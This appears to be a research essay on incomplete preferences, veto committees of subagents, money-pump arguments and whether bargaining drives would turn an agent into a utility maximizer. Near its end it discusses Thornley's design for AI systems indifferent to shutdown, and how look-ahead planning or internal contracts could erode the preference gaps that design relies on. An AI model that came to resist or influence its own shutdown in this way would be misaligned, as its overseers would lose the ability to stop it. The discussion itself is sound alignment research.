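Wentworth's essay dealt only with outcomes that are certain. He conjectured that a committee, this time of Bayesian utility maximisers, could also represent an efficient system facing uncertainty, and he called this a wide-open problem. The 2004 theorem addresses a related question. It assumes independence, whereas Wentworth wanted to derive the committee from the premise that a system doesn't waste resources. It also takes the probabilities as known and doesn't cover preferences that depend on the path the agent has taken.

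### Disagreement about facts

The members in a multi-utility representation agree about the odds and want different things. Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, a paper he had first circulated in 1986, reverses this. His agent has one utility function u but a whole set Π of probability distributions, because it doesn't know how likely events are. It prefers x to y exactly when

E_π[u(x)] > E_π[u(y)] for every π in Π.

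Suppose an agent cares only about money and thinks the chance of rain tomorrow is somewhere between 40% and 60%. It is offered a bet that wins $10 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. The expected value ranges from −$2 to +$2, so the agent has no preference between betting and not betting. Adding a dollar to both outcomes changes the range to −$1 to +$3, and the agent still has no preference. Adding $3 instead would make it prefer to bet. An agent with only one goal can therefore pass the sweetening test for incomparability.

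Bewley adds an inertia assumption, under which the agent leaves the status quo only for something it prefers. He says that inertia is consistent with rationality but doesn't follow from it. A committee with vetoes needs the same assumption, because its ranking alone doesn't imply that it will keep the status quo.

Karni and Vierø (2020), in *Comparative Incompleteness*, allow both kinds of gap and describe how to measure them separately. We can measure gaps in belief by comparing a bet on rain with a lottery that has the same prizes and known odds. The agent above can't rank the two when the lottery's chance of winning is anywhere from 40% to 60%. In their model, the width of this range equals the spread in the agent's probabilities, whatever the stakes. We can measure gaps in taste by looking for sure payments that the agent can't rank against a lottery with known odds. The rain agent has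 no gaps in taste, but the pizza agent has a gap even when nothing is uncertain.

People seem to have gaps in belief in practice, not just in theory. *Revealed Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (2016) reports evidence of incomplete preferences that arise because people hold several probabilities for an ambiguous event. These probabilities can be modeled as a committee, but its members would all have the same goals, and good enough evidence about the event would make them agree.

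### Other gaps without drives

Limited computation can also produce incomplete preferences. Suppose a delivery robot only wants to arrive quickly but has little time to plan. It estimates that route A takes 30 to 40 minutes and route B takes 35 to 45, and it switches only if it can show that the other route is faster. Because the ranges overlap, it won't switch from A to B or from B to A. If clearing an obstacle takes a minute off route A, the ranges still overlap, and a robot on route B still won't switch. A committee would make the same choices if each member assumed one possible set of journey times and vetoed any switch to a route that was slower by those times. These members are guesses about the roads, and more computing time would rule out most of them.

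In *Preference Structures*, Nishimura and Ok (2018) give a general model of such cases, which separates the comparisons an agent finds easy from the choices it makes when it has to pick. The easy comparisons are transitive but may not cover every pair, while the choices cover every pair but may form cycles when the comparison is hard. They prove that the easy comparisons can always be represented as those on which a set of rankings all agree. An agent that merely finds some comparisons difficult will therefore fit the veto rule.

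Incomplete preferences can also come from vague values. In 1962 Robert Aumann gave the example of someone who prefers a cup of cocoa to a lottery with a 75% chance of coffee and a 25% chance of tea, but prefers the lottery when the odds are reversed. She won't name the exact odds at which she would be indifferent. If coffee scores 0 and tea scores 1, cocoa could score anything from 0.25 to 0.75. Each exact score gives a utility function, and the two at the ends of the range make a committee with her preferences. But it would be odd to say that she has a drive to value cocoa at 0.25, because she has a single standard that she hasn't made precise.

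Incomplete preferences don't require anything that resembles a value. The pizza agent has only five strict preferences, so a program with a list of five approved swaps would make the same swaps as the committee. *Ordered Sets for Data Analysis* interprets the linear orders as "scales", such as the price, age and model of a car. A scale may correspond to a drive in some agents, but we would need separate evidence of the drive.

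### Does selection favour real committees?

One reader of Wentworth's essay raised the related worry that representation theorems can prove too much, because if we can describe everything with a utility function, the description may not be useful. People who say that the mind consists of subagents seem to mean more than that its preferences have gaps but no cycles. If so, the theorem proves too little about minds to support their claim.

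Wentworth gave two replies. One was that the absence of cycles is a serious constraint. He compared it to a property of electric fields: moving an electron between two points takes the same energy by every path. Most possible fields lack this property, and those that have it are the ones we can describe with a single potential, which corresponds to a utility function. A calculation supports him. If a coin toss decided an agent's preference between each pair of ten options, the chance of having no cycle would be 10!/2⁴⁵, or about one in ten million.

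I think this answers the charge that the theorem is empty. But it is a constraint on behaviour, and the rain agent, the delivery robot and the list of approved swaps all satisfy it.

He also replied that a system made of subagents won't waste resources on cycles, however evolution rearranges the subagents. Most other designs avoid cycles only if they happen to behave like a set of subagents, and a small mutation is likely to disrupt that behaviour. Evolution should therefore have a smoother path to efficient designs among systems of subagents. He conjectured that committee-like behaviour generally won't evolve without a committee-like structure.

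This is a conjecture, and Wentworth offered neither a proof nor a simulation. The argument also seems to favour a wider class of designs than he had in mind. An agent with one utility function avoids cycles however evolution changes that function, and so does the delivery robot however its estimates change. Three drives that decide by majority vote can have cyclic preferences, so having several drives is not enough to prevent cycles. At best the argument supports designs whose decision rule prevents cycles, and a committee with vetoes is one of several. It is also unclear how far an argument about single mutations applies to a neural network, since training typically adjusts many parameters at once.

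Whether an agent is built as a committee or only behaves like one affects what we can predict about it. If the pizza agent contains two drives, they might agree on which topping to have on which evening. The delivery robot has no separate drives that could reach such an agreement, even though the same formula describes its choices.

### What to look for inside a network

Wentworth expected the question to be settled by looking inside. He imagined a scan of all the connections in a human brain, and was willing to bet that it would look more like several negotiating optimisers than a single one, though he doubted that either picture was complete. In an artificial network, researchers can intervene on the internal activity as well as observe it, which allows a stricter test than any record of choices. Three findings would count in favour of a committee:

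- Separable components. Researchers could identify parts or patterns of activity that they can strengthen or weaken one at a time, without disrupting the network's general abilities.
- A ranking for each component. Its activity would order outcomes consistently, including outcomes that the researchers hadn't used to find it, and the components would disagree about the pairs that the agent leaves unranked.
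- A blocking effect. Activating any one component's objection would stop a change that the agent otherwise accepts, and suppressing the only objection would let a blocked change go through.

A test of the blocking effect needs a control, because a single utility function can also have several parts. Suppose a network adds up one score for pepperoni and another for mushroom. Strengthening the mushroom score could make the network refuse pepperoni, just as a veto would. Researchers can distinguish the two cases by increasing the gain in the pepperoni score while holding the loss in the mushroom score fixed. A large enough gain will outweigh the loss if the network adds the scores, but no gain will overcome a veto.

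Researchers using these tests could still mistake a set of beliefs for a set of drives. A network that keeps two estimates of the chance of rain, and acts only when both favour acting, would have separable components that can each block a decision. To tell the cases apart, researchers could give the network better information about the weather. The two estimates should then converge and the blocking should stop. Two drives that rank pepperoni and mushroom differently would still conflict even if every fact about the pizzas were known.

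## Can a committee with vetoes be money-pumped?

A veto committee can't be led into a loss, because no series of trades it accepts leaves any member worse off than at the start. But it may refuse trades that would have made every member better off in the end, and so finish with a dominated outcome.

### Why accepted trades never add up to a loss

Give each member i a utility function uᵢ, multiply it by any positive weight wᵢ, and add up the results:

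W(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x)

The committee accepts a trade from x to y only if no member's utility falls and at least one member's rises. Every weight is positive, so W(y) > W(x). Since W rises with each accepted trade, no series of trades can return the committee to its starting point. Nor can the committee end with the same goods minus a fee, unless some member prefers to pay the fee.

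Wentworth's looser rule also allows swaps that benefit nobody, so W may stay the same after a swap, but it still can't fall. The agent could repeatedly swap two equally good pizzas without losing anything.

The committee rejects some trades that raise W, so W isn't its utility function, even though W ranks every option. Suppose each member values its own topping at five dollars, as before, and the weights are equal. Swapping pepperoni for mushroom plus a dollar would raise W from 5 to 7, but the pepperoni member vetoes the swap.

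A trader can still sell to this committee. If it has a plain cheese pizza, it will pay any price under five dollars for one with pepperoni and mushrooms, because both members would be better off. It won't pay extra for pepperoni alone, because the member who wants mushrooms would share the cost and get no benefit.

The proof depends on three conditions:

- The same members vote every time. Suppose the pepperoni member has no vote today and the mushroom member has none tomorrow. The agent will pay a dollar today to swap pepperoni for mushroom and a dollar tomorrow to swap back.
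- The members' utilities stay fixed. If both members want mushroom today and pepperoni tomorrow, the agent pays for the same round trip. An agent with a single changing utility function has this problem too.
- The committee compares each trade with what it holds now. Suppose it has a pizza with both toppings but still compares offers with the plain cheese it had an hour ago. It will then give up a topping for nothing, because one topping is better than none.

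The condition about voting could easily fail in a real system. Wentworth suggests that a drive has a veto only over decisions that affect its goal. This is harmless if the drive is active for all of those decisions, but if it is sometimes dormant, the agent can be exploited.

### Trading down and taking a detour

Now let X be a pepperoni pizza, X+ the same pizza plus a dollar, and Y a mushroom pizza. The agent prefers X+ to X but doesn't rank Y against either. *Why Not Subagents?* calls this pattern "strong incompleteness". The two members score the options as follows:

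| Option | Pepperoni member | Mushroom member |
|---|---|---|
| X (pepperoni) | 5 | 0 |
| X+ (pepperoni plus $1) | 6 | 1 |
| Y (mushroom) | 0 | 5 |

Suppose the agent has X+, and a trader offers to swap it for Y, then Y for X. An agent that swaps freely between unranked options may accept both offers. Neither swap goes against its preferences, but it has traded down, ending up with the pizza it started with and a dollar less. The veto committee avoids this because the pepperoni member, who would drop from 6 to 0, vetoes the first swap.

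The veto that prevents a sure loss also prevents a sure gain when the trades run in reverse. The agent now starts with X. One neighbour offers Y for X, and another offers X+ for Y, but nobody will trade X+ for X directly. Making both trades would leave each member a dollar better off. But the first would take the pepperoni member from 5 to 0, so it vetoes that trade, and the agent keeps X when it could have had X+.

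The missed gain can be large. If the second neighbour offered a thousand dollars with the pepperoni pizza, a committee that judged each swap separately would still refuse the mushroom pizza. Short-sightedness is part of the reason, since an agent with a complete ranking that preferred pepperoni to mushroom and never looked ahead would also miss the thousand dollars.

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson distinguishes missing a gain from being exploited. He imagines a trader who makes an endless series of offers, each for more money than the last. The agent can stop at any point and keep what it has, but if it accepts every offer, it must return the money and pay a fee. Wherever it stops, it could have had more by stopping later. Even an agent that prefers more money to less must therefore miss a sure gain, so missing one can't in general be a sign of irrationality. This is a reasonable defence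 for an agent facing endless offers, but the detour has only two steps. An agent that had a complete ranking and looked ahead would finish with X+, or with Y if it liked Y at least as much.

Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels argue that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. An agent that traded on such judgements might be open to a money pump. Handfield (2013), in *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*, replies that a rational agent may instead regard some of the options as incommensurate, and reasonably keep what it has to avoid choosing badly among them. He calls this a heuristic. It fails in the detour, because refusing a trade can also mean losing access to later ones.

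### Gustafsson's money pump for incomplete preferences

Gustafsson argues that any agent with incomplete preferences is irrational, whether or not it follows a veto rule. He begins with trading down, where an agent that makes both swaps pays a dollar for something it could have kept for free, and asks which swap was the mistake.

The mistake was giving up X+ in the first place. It can't have been the later swap from mushroom to pepperoni, because by then the extra dollar was out of reach and the agent didn't prefer either remaining pizza to the other. Gustafsson adds that whether a choice was rational when it was made can't depend on what the agent happens to do later. Giving up X+ for Y is therefore a mistake even if the agent then keeps Y. A rational agent with gaps in its preferences must refuse the first swap as a precaution, as the veto committee does.

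This precaution stops the agent from trading down but exposes it to a longer scheme, which Gustafsson calls the Precaution Money Pump. Suppose the agent has a pepperoni pizza and knows that a trader will make up to four offers, stopping as soon as the agent accepts one.

| Offer | What the agent has if it accepts |
|---|---|
| 1 | Pepperoni minus $1 |
| 2 | Pepperoni minus $2 |
| 3 | Mushroom |
| 4 | Mushroom minus $1 |

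If the agent refuses all four, it keeps the pepperoni pizza and pays nothing. Gustafsson works backwards from the last offer:

1. At offer 4, the agent doesn't rank pepperoni against mushroom minus $1, so it may choose either.
2. At offer 3, refusing could therefore leave it with mushroom minus $1, which is worse than the mushroom pizza on offer. Refusing can't lead to anything it prefers to mushroom, so it should accept.
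3. At offer 2, the choice is in effect between pepperoni minus $2 and the mushroom pizza it would accept next. It doesn't rank these, so it may choose either.
4. At offer 1, refusing could leave it with pepperoni minus $2 and can't lead to anything it prefers to pepperoni minus $1. So it accepts, and pays a dollar for a pizza it already had.

Apart from reasoning backwards, and the stipulation that a gap survives some souring, the argument rests on these assumptions:

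- It is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for nothing.
- Whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach, not on options it has already passed up. Gustafsson calls this decision-tree separability.
- Whether a choice is rational doesn't depend on what the agent actually does later.
- If an agent's beliefs and preferences are rational, an irrational series of choices must contain at least one irrational choice.
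- If a gap survives a small loss added to one option, it also survives some small loss added to the other.
- The series of offers is possible, and preferences that would force an agent to act irrationally in any possible situation are irrational in every situation.

The last assumption rules out the defence that an agent will probably never meet such a trader. The argument is important because Gustafsson relies on completeness when he defends transitivity, continuity and the stronger versions of independence.

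A veto committee that keeps its pizza by default would not pay. The pepperoni member would veto offer 4, so the committee can predict that it will still have pepperoni at the end and has no reason to accept any of the earlier offers.

Gustafsson considers an agent that is certain it will follow a tie-breaking rule of this kind. He replies that his case for taking precautions doesn't depend on what the agent expects to do. In his view, if accepting offer 4 would be rational, the agent should guard against accepting it, even if it knows it will refuse. He may be right about what rationality permits, but his argument fails as a prediction about this committee, because the trader never gets the dollar.

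### Thornley's policy

In a 2023 reply to Gustafsson, the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed that an agent with gaps can follow a policy of never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. An agent with this policy that gives up X+ for Y will then refuse X. Likewise, if it has refused the mushroom pizza at offer 3, it will refuse mushroom minus $1 at offer 4. Refusing offer 3 therefore carries no risk, and the Precaution Money Pump no longer works.

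Thornley also argues that the policy never makes an agent choose against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive, it knows the offers in advance and it can reason backwards. Suppose the agent can take A now or move on to a choice between B and C. It will move on only if B or C is no worse than A. The policy would conflict with the agent's preferences if it ruled out B for being worse than A, leaving only C, when the agent preferred B to C. But by transitivity, C would then also be worse than A, so the agent would have taken A.

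*Money-Pump Arguments* had already discussed a similar idea, which Gustafsson calls the Conservative Approach. The agent adopts a plan and sticks to it unless it prefers to do something else. Gustafsson accepts that this would block his argument if rationality required it, but he doesn't think it does. At offer 4, the only thing that counted against mushroom minus $1 was the cheaper mushroom pizza at offer 3, which is no longer available. If the agent doesn't prefer pepperoni to mushroom minus $1, Gustafsson can't see why accepting would be irrational.

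However, Thornley doesn't need rationality to require the policy. He asks whether capable artificial agents will end up with complete preferences, and any agent that follows the policy avoids exploitation. The policy does require the agent to remember every option it has turned down, whereas a veto committee only needs to know which option it has now.

The policy alone doesn't solve the problem of the detour, because an agent that keeps X has never turned down X+, only a swap that would have led to it. The agent needs to look ahead to see that refusing Y means giving up X+.

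### Petersen's rule for choosing plans

Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) gives a rule that covers both trading down and the detour. Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if its preferences never force it into a sure loss, and opportunistic if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when its preferences would permit either. The veto committee that judges each swap separately is unexploitable but not opportunistic.

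His rule, dynamic strong maximality, extends strong maximality, from Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). Under strong maximality, the agent crosses out every option that is worse than another, then anything it finds exactly as good as an option already crossed out, and so on. The second step matters only for agents with intransitive preferences. A veto committee's ranking is transitive, so any option exactly as good as a crossed-out one is also worse than some other option, and the first step has already removed it.

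Petersen applies the rule to whole plans instead of single swaps. At any point, the agent may follow a plan if:

- the plan is strongly maximal among those still available, and
- no plan that was available earlier was better than it.

The condition about earlier plans serves the same purpose as Thornley's policy. It only narrows the choice among plans that the agent already finds acceptable, so it never makes the agent choose something it likes less.

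Petersen proves that when the agent knows what offers are coming, any plan it may choose at the start remains acceptable as the agent carries it out. The agent also never later finds acceptable a plan it would have rejected at the start. It therefore always reaches an undominated outcome, and it can reach any of them.

The result also holds when chance events affect the outcome, provided the agent's preferences stay stable. If the agent makes a new plan at each step, the proof also requires that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. The proof doesn't need this condition if the agent works backwards from the end. However, an agent that works backwards using Bradley's original rule can still miss a sure gain.

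### Whether planning rescues the detour

An agent that starts with X can end up with X, Y or X+. Petersen's rule excludes X, because X+ is better and available. The agent must therefore take Y, the mushroom pizza. It may then keep Y or swap it for X+, and it avoids a dominated outcome either way.

But Petersen's agent doesn't behave like a committee with vetoes. If it keeps the mushroom pizza, the pepperoni member has gone from 5 to 0, which the veto was supposed to prevent. The rule guarantees only that the agent couldn't have had an option it ranks higher, so a member can still end up worse off than at the start.

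A committee could get both guarantees by voting on complete plans and comparing each with what it had at the start. Both members gain from making the two swaps, so neither objects, and the pepperoni member vetoes any plan that stops at mushroom. But once the agent has the mushroom pizza, the mushroom member is at 5 and the second swap would take it down to 1, so it will veto that swap if it still can. The pepperoni member expects this and vetoes the first swap, which leaves the agent stuck with X again.

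Looking ahead helps only when every member would accept the second swap when it is offered, which here takes at least five dollars on top of the pepperoni pizza. The committee can therefore miss a large total gain if it comes in smaller steps. A chain of 1,000 swaps that alternate between mushroom and pepperoni, each adding one dollar, would leave the agent with its original pizza and $1,000. But one member would veto the last swap, so another would veto the one before it, and so on back to the start. The committee would refuse the first swap even if it knew about all the others.

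Looking ahead doesn't make the committee exploitable if it can always refuse an offer and keep what it has. At the last offer, it accepts only if no member loses. At each earlier offer, refusing leads to something at least as good for every member as what the committee has now, and it accepts only if accepting leads to something better still. So no member ends up worse off than at the start. To gain from the detour as well, the committee would need a way to bind its members to a plan, such as a contract.

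An agent can also miss the detour because it doesn't know that the second neighbour exists. Petersen attributes this to a lack of knowledge, which agents with complete preferences can have too. An agent that is exactly indifferent between pepperoni and mushroom might keep its pepperoni pizza and learn only later that mushroom would have led to the extra dollar.

### Does a rule for plans fill the gaps?

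Following a special rule to avoid dominated outcomes might gradually make an agent behave as if its preferences were complete. Petersen calls this trammelling. He argues that it doesn't happen when the agent has taken every possible series of offers into account. Choosing one of several acceptable plans doesn't make the others unacceptable, just as picking a novel over a film tonight doesn't mean a person has started to prefer novels. This part of his case is a conceptual argument, not a theorem.

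He does have theorems for agents that encounter offers they had never considered. If the new offers only give new routes to familiar options, no gaps close. If they add new options, some gaps may close in practice, but the agent can always choose freely among at least as many options as there are classes of comparable options.

The bound assumes that comparability is transitive, meaning that if A is comparable with B and B with C, then A is comparable with C. The pizza committee violates this assumption because it prefers pepperoni plus five dollars to both plain pepperoni and mushroom, but doesn't rank plain pepperoni against mushroom. The bound therefore doesn't apply to this committee, or to any other that doesn't rank two options but would prefer one of them if it were sweetened enough.

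In the comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth objected that the agent picks a plan at the start and then acts as if it had complete preferences that match the plan. On his view, all the trammelling happens at the beginning. Petersen replied that one choice doesn't let us predict the next. An agent that picks Y from X, X+ and Y might pick X+ if it faced the same menu again.

Treating the agent as indifferent between X+ and Y also gives wrong predictions, because it might still choose X+ after someone adds a dollar to Y. Petersen is right that the agent's preferences still have a gap, but an observer who sees the agent carry out only one plan may never detect it.

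The disagreement matters because Thornley wants to use gaps to design AI systems that accept being shut down. He hopes that a system that doesn't rank running against being shut down won't spend resources on influencing which happens. Another commenter pointed out that the detour seems to threaten this, because an agent that looks ahead will deliberately move from X to Y if it can then reach X+, even though it doesn't prefer Y to X. Petersen answered that Thornley's design includes further requirements to prevent such behaviour, and that his own rule was never meant to be sufficient.

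### The case for complete preferences

Some of Thornley's critics argue that completeness demands less of an agent, without claiming that an agent with gaps will lose money. Without completeness, the agent needs to know the offers in advance, reason backwards and follow a special policy. Thornley accepted this description of the trade-off. An agent with a complete ranking also has to look ahead to benefit from the detour, but it doesn't need to remember what it turned down, and no part of it will want to stop halfway. If it likes X at least as much as Y, it will swap Y for X+ when offered the trade.

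Other critics say that avoiding exploitation is too low a standard. A rock has no preferences and can't be exploited, but nobody would call it a capable agent. These critics want an example of a system that has gaps in its preferences and still pursues its goals effectively. Thornley answers that an agent can be arbitrarily powerful and still leave Y unranked against X and X+. It could have any number of these gaps and behave quite differently from a utility maximiser. This shows that such an agent is possible, but not that ordinary training would produce one.

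Completeness may also be less demanding than it sounds. Gustafsson compares a complete ranking to a calculator, which can work out the sum of any two numbers without storing every answer. An agent likewise needs only a procedure that ranks whichever options it compares. A system that scores every option has such a procedure, but a committee with vetoes does not.

Wentworth doubts that examples with a few offers tell us much about a world with many chances to trade. This doesn't undermine Petersen's theorems, which apply to finite series of offers of any length. But for a veto committee, more chances to trade probably mean more detours, and so more gains that it can reach only by crossing a gap.

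Thornley thinks that developers who try to build the most powerful agent they can may well end up with something close to a utility maximiser. He denies only that the threat of money pumps would make an agent fill in the gaps in its preferences. The detour gives such an agent a stronger reason to change than a money pump does, because every member wants the dollar that the agent misses.

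## Would the drives, or training, remove the vetoes?

If the members of a veto committee could make binding promises, the committee could collect gains it otherwise misses. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and David Lorell argue that the members would use such promises to bargain away their vetoes, and that the agent would come to maximize a single utility function. They credit the argument to Nate Soares, who convinced Wentworth that his 2019 conclusion was wrong. They now hold that an agent with gaps in its preferences follows a dominated strategy, because it could do better even by its original preferences if it committed itself to a fuller ranking.

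Wentworth and Soares had left the argument undeveloped for more than a year when Thornley entered his shutdown proposal in a contest. If the drives in a system built on that proposal bargained with each other, the system might lose the gaps in its preferences that its designers were relying on. Wentworth and Lorell offer an intuitive sketch and hope someone else will make it rigorous.

### The contract

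Their committee is the pair who share a pizza, named after themselves. They score the toppings as follows:

| Pizza | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Anchovy is therefore unranked against both other toppings, which makes their combined preferences strongly incomplete.

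Before anyone offers them a swap, John and David sign a contract. John gives up his veto over swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and in return David gives up his veto over swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. Their joint ranking is now complete: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese.

A small case shows what they gain. (The case and its arithmetic are new here and don't come from the essay.) Suppose they start with mushroom or anchovy, with equal chance, and then get a single offer, which is anchovy or pepperoni, again with equal chance. Each row of this table has a probability of one quarter:

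| Start | Offer | Result with vetoes | Result with the contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | Anchovy | Mushroom | Anchovy |
| Mushroom | Pepperoni | Pepperoni | Pepperoni |
| Anchovy | Anchovy | Anchovy | Anchovy |
| Anchovy | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Pepperoni |

With vetoes, David averages 2.25 and John 1.75. With the contract, David averages 2.5 and John 2. They get anchovy half the time either way, so the only overall change is that pepperoni replaces mushroom in a quarter of cases, and both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

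If they instead start with anchovy three times in four, David has to concede more often than John. If both always concede, David's average falls from 2.625 to 2.5, so he won't sign. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomizing. John always concedes, but David does so only with probability 1/3. They again end up with anchovy as often as before, and David's average rises to 2.75 while John's rises from 1.375 to 1.5.

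John and David draw the random number once, when they sign, and stick to the result. If David tossed a coin at every offer instead, the committee might accept a swap one day and refuse it the next, and no fixed ranking would describe its choices.

### Why only utility maximizers are stable

*Why Not Subagents?* argues that the same trick works for any strongly incomplete preferences. Here b is the better of the two ranked options, a is the worse, and c is the third option. The trick adds a preference for c over a with one probability and a preference for b over c with another. Raising the first probability makes c more common and raising the second makes it less common, so some combination leaves c's frequency unchanged. The net effect is that b sometimes replaces a, and every member prefers b to a.

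If the preferences aren't strongly incomplete, a utility function can represent them. Suppose the agent ranks neither x against y nor y against z. If it ranked x against z, y would be unranked against both, and the preferences would be strongly incomplete. So it doesn't rank x against z either, and the options fall into groups with no preferences inside a group. If the agent prefers an option in one group to an option in another, it must prefer everything in the first group to everything in the second, or the preferences would again be strongly incomplete. We can number the groups from worst to best and use the numbers as utilities.

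Wentworth and Lorell conclude that strongly incomplete preferences are unstable. The members can gain from another contract as long as any such preferences remain, and once none do, the agent is a utility maximizer. They leave open which utility function it ends up with, and call that a bargaining problem.

Whether a gap counts as strong depends on which options are available. Suppose David wins the draw in the randomized contract and keeps his veto. The committee now prefers both anchovy and pepperoni to mushroom but doesn't rank them against each other. Among the five pizzas, this looks like a tie. But if someone offers a small coin with the pepperoni, David will still refuse to give up anchovy for it, and the preferences are strongly incomplete again. Any gap that survives sweetening becomes strong when the sweetened option is available, so a committee whose options include money has a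 reason to keep negotiating until no such gaps are left.

### What the finished ranking would look like

The economist John Harsanyi worked out in 1955 what form a complete group ranking must take, in a paper that *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) calls the seminal work on combining preferences under risk. His theorem assumes that every member and the group as a whole rank lotteries by expected utility, and that the group finds one lottery at least as good as another whenever every member does. The group's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the members':

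u₀ = θ₁u₁ + θ₂u₂ + … + θₙuₙ + γ

No weight θᵢ is negative, and the constant γ makes no difference to the ranking.

In the pizza example, if David's weight is w and John's is 1 − w, pepperoni scores 3 − w, anchovy 1 + 2w and mushroom 2 − w.

| David's weight | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Pepperoni, mushroom, anchovy |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom |
| Above 2/3 | Anchovy, pepperoni, mushroom |

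Full concession gives the middle ranking. The randomized contract corresponds to a weight of exactly 2/3. At that weight, pepperoni and anchovy tie, and David's draw breaks the tie.

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the group's ranking is complete, so it doesn't show that a committee must complete its ranking. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences* (Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, 2015) drops that assumption and finds that a set of weighted sums, rather than a single one, can then represent the group. In the extreme case, the group prefers one option to another only when every member agrees, which is the veto rule. A committee could also settle between the veto rule and a complete ranking. If John and David agreed only that David's weight should be at least one half, they would remove one veto, because anchovy would beat mushroom under every weight they allowed. The other veto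 would remain, leaving anchovy and pepperoni unranked.

A result that doesn't assume completeness gives the contract argument better support. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) consider a machine that acts for several people, its principals. A policy is Pareto-optimal, or efficient, if no other policy would be better for one principal without being worse for another. Critch and Russell prove that every efficient policy maximizes some weighted sum of the principals' expected utilities, provided the machine can choose between policies at random when it starts.

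In the proof, each policy is a point whose coordinates are the two principals' expected utilities. Randomizing between two policies gives the points on the line between them, so the possible results fill a polygon with no dents. Every efficient policy lies on the polygon's outer edge, where it is the furthest point in some direction, and that direction gives the weights. An observer can therefore find weights that explain any efficient policy John and David choose.

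### Members with different beliefs

The contract argument assumes that John and David expect the same offers. If David thinks they will often have anchovy and John thinks they rarely will, they may find no probabilities that both consider a good deal. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that bets or insurance might rescue the argument, and Critch and Russell had already shown how this would work.

In their example, a robot has to divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure that it is red and Bob is 90% sure that it is green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this bet to sharing.

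No robot with fixed weights can deliver that result. Unless one person's weight is at least twice the other's, the robot splits the cake. With more unequal weights it gives the whole cake to the favoured person, whatever the colour. (If one weight is exactly double the other, it could do either, but even then it can't give both people an expected 27.)

An efficient robot has to shift its weights as it learns. At each step it maximizes

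w₁ · P₁(observations) · E₁[u₁] + w₂ · P₂(observations) · E₂[u₂],

where P₁ is the probability that Alice's original beliefs gave to what the robot has since observed, allowing for its own actions, and E₁ is the expected value by her beliefs. The terms for Bob work in the same way. Suppose they start with equal weights and the cake turns out to be red. Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 13.5, compared with 10 for splitting it. If they had agreed about the colour, their weights would have kept the same ratio, which is Harsanyi's case.

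A committee whose members disagree about the facts could therefore give up its vetoes without acquiring fixed priorities. To an outsider, its goals would seem to change as new evidence arrived. We can still describe it as a single maximizer, because an efficient policy is also the best policy for an imaginary problem in which a hidden coin flip decides whether the world works as Alice thinks and her utility counts, or as Bob thinks and his counts. *Why Not Subagents?* concludes that an efficient committee is a utility maximizer, but in this case that is true only in a rather artificial sense, because neither Alice nor Bob believes the coin exists.

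Disagreement may matter less for drives within one agent, since they might all rely on the same model of the world.

### Would the members keep their promises?

The contract asks each member to accept swaps that it dislikes when they come. Here is what happens in the equal-chance case if each of them can decide separately whether to give up his veto, with David's average first:

| | John keeps his veto | John concedes |
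|---|---|---|
| David keeps his veto | 2.25, 1.75 | 2.75, 1.5 |
| David concedes | 2, 2.25 | 2.5, 2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by keeping his veto, whatever the other does, but both are worse off if they keep their vetoes than if they both give them up. Without a way to enforce the contract, we should expect the vetoes to stay.

Other alignment researchers have compared vetoes to a prisoner's dilemma, and suggest that drives within one agent may cooperate more easily than two strangers. Cooperation is easier when the parties resemble each other or can inspect each other's workings, and parts of one mind may fit this description better. On this view, an agent should be more coherent if its drives are more similar or if it works on resolving its internal conflicts. This is a plausible conjecture, but it depends on how far results on cooperation between idealized programs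 extend to drives within an agent.

A deal also has to be worth the trouble of making it. In the randomized contract, John and David each gain only 0.125 on average, so if either loses more than that by negotiating, the vetoes remain. They may not agree on terms either. Both would gain if David conceded with any probability between 1/6 and 2/3, but John wants a high probability and David a low one. One reader of the essay pointed to the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, which shows that two rational parties can't always make a worthwhile trade when each has private information about what the trade is worth to them. For example, David might pretend that anchovy matters more to him than it does.

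Wentworth and Lorell use markets to challenge economists, most of whom deny that real markets have a representative agent. They argue that either the market already behaves like one maximizer, or traders' vetoes are blocking gains and a third party could make money by arranging contracts to capture them. A third possibility is that the contracts would cost more to arrange than they would bring in.

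Sometimes one member has nothing to trade. If nobody ever offers anchovy to a committee that has mushroom, John has no concession to make, and David would get nothing in return for giving up his veto. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that their argument doesn't cover offers with zero probability. A reader suggested that irreversible choices raise this problem in practice. If reaching a better outcome requires one person's death, the other can't make it up to him afterwards.

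The argument also requires much more of drives than the veto rule does. A drive only has to respond to the option on offer to block a change, but it would have to predict the offers, compare policies and bind itself to sign a contract. A tendency that merely ranks outcomes may be unable to do any of this.

### Short-sighted traders with long-sighted contracts

John and David plan ahead when they sign the contract, but once trading starts they judge each offer as if it were the last. *Why Not Subagents?* calls this "inconsistent myopia" and suggests two ways to deal with it.

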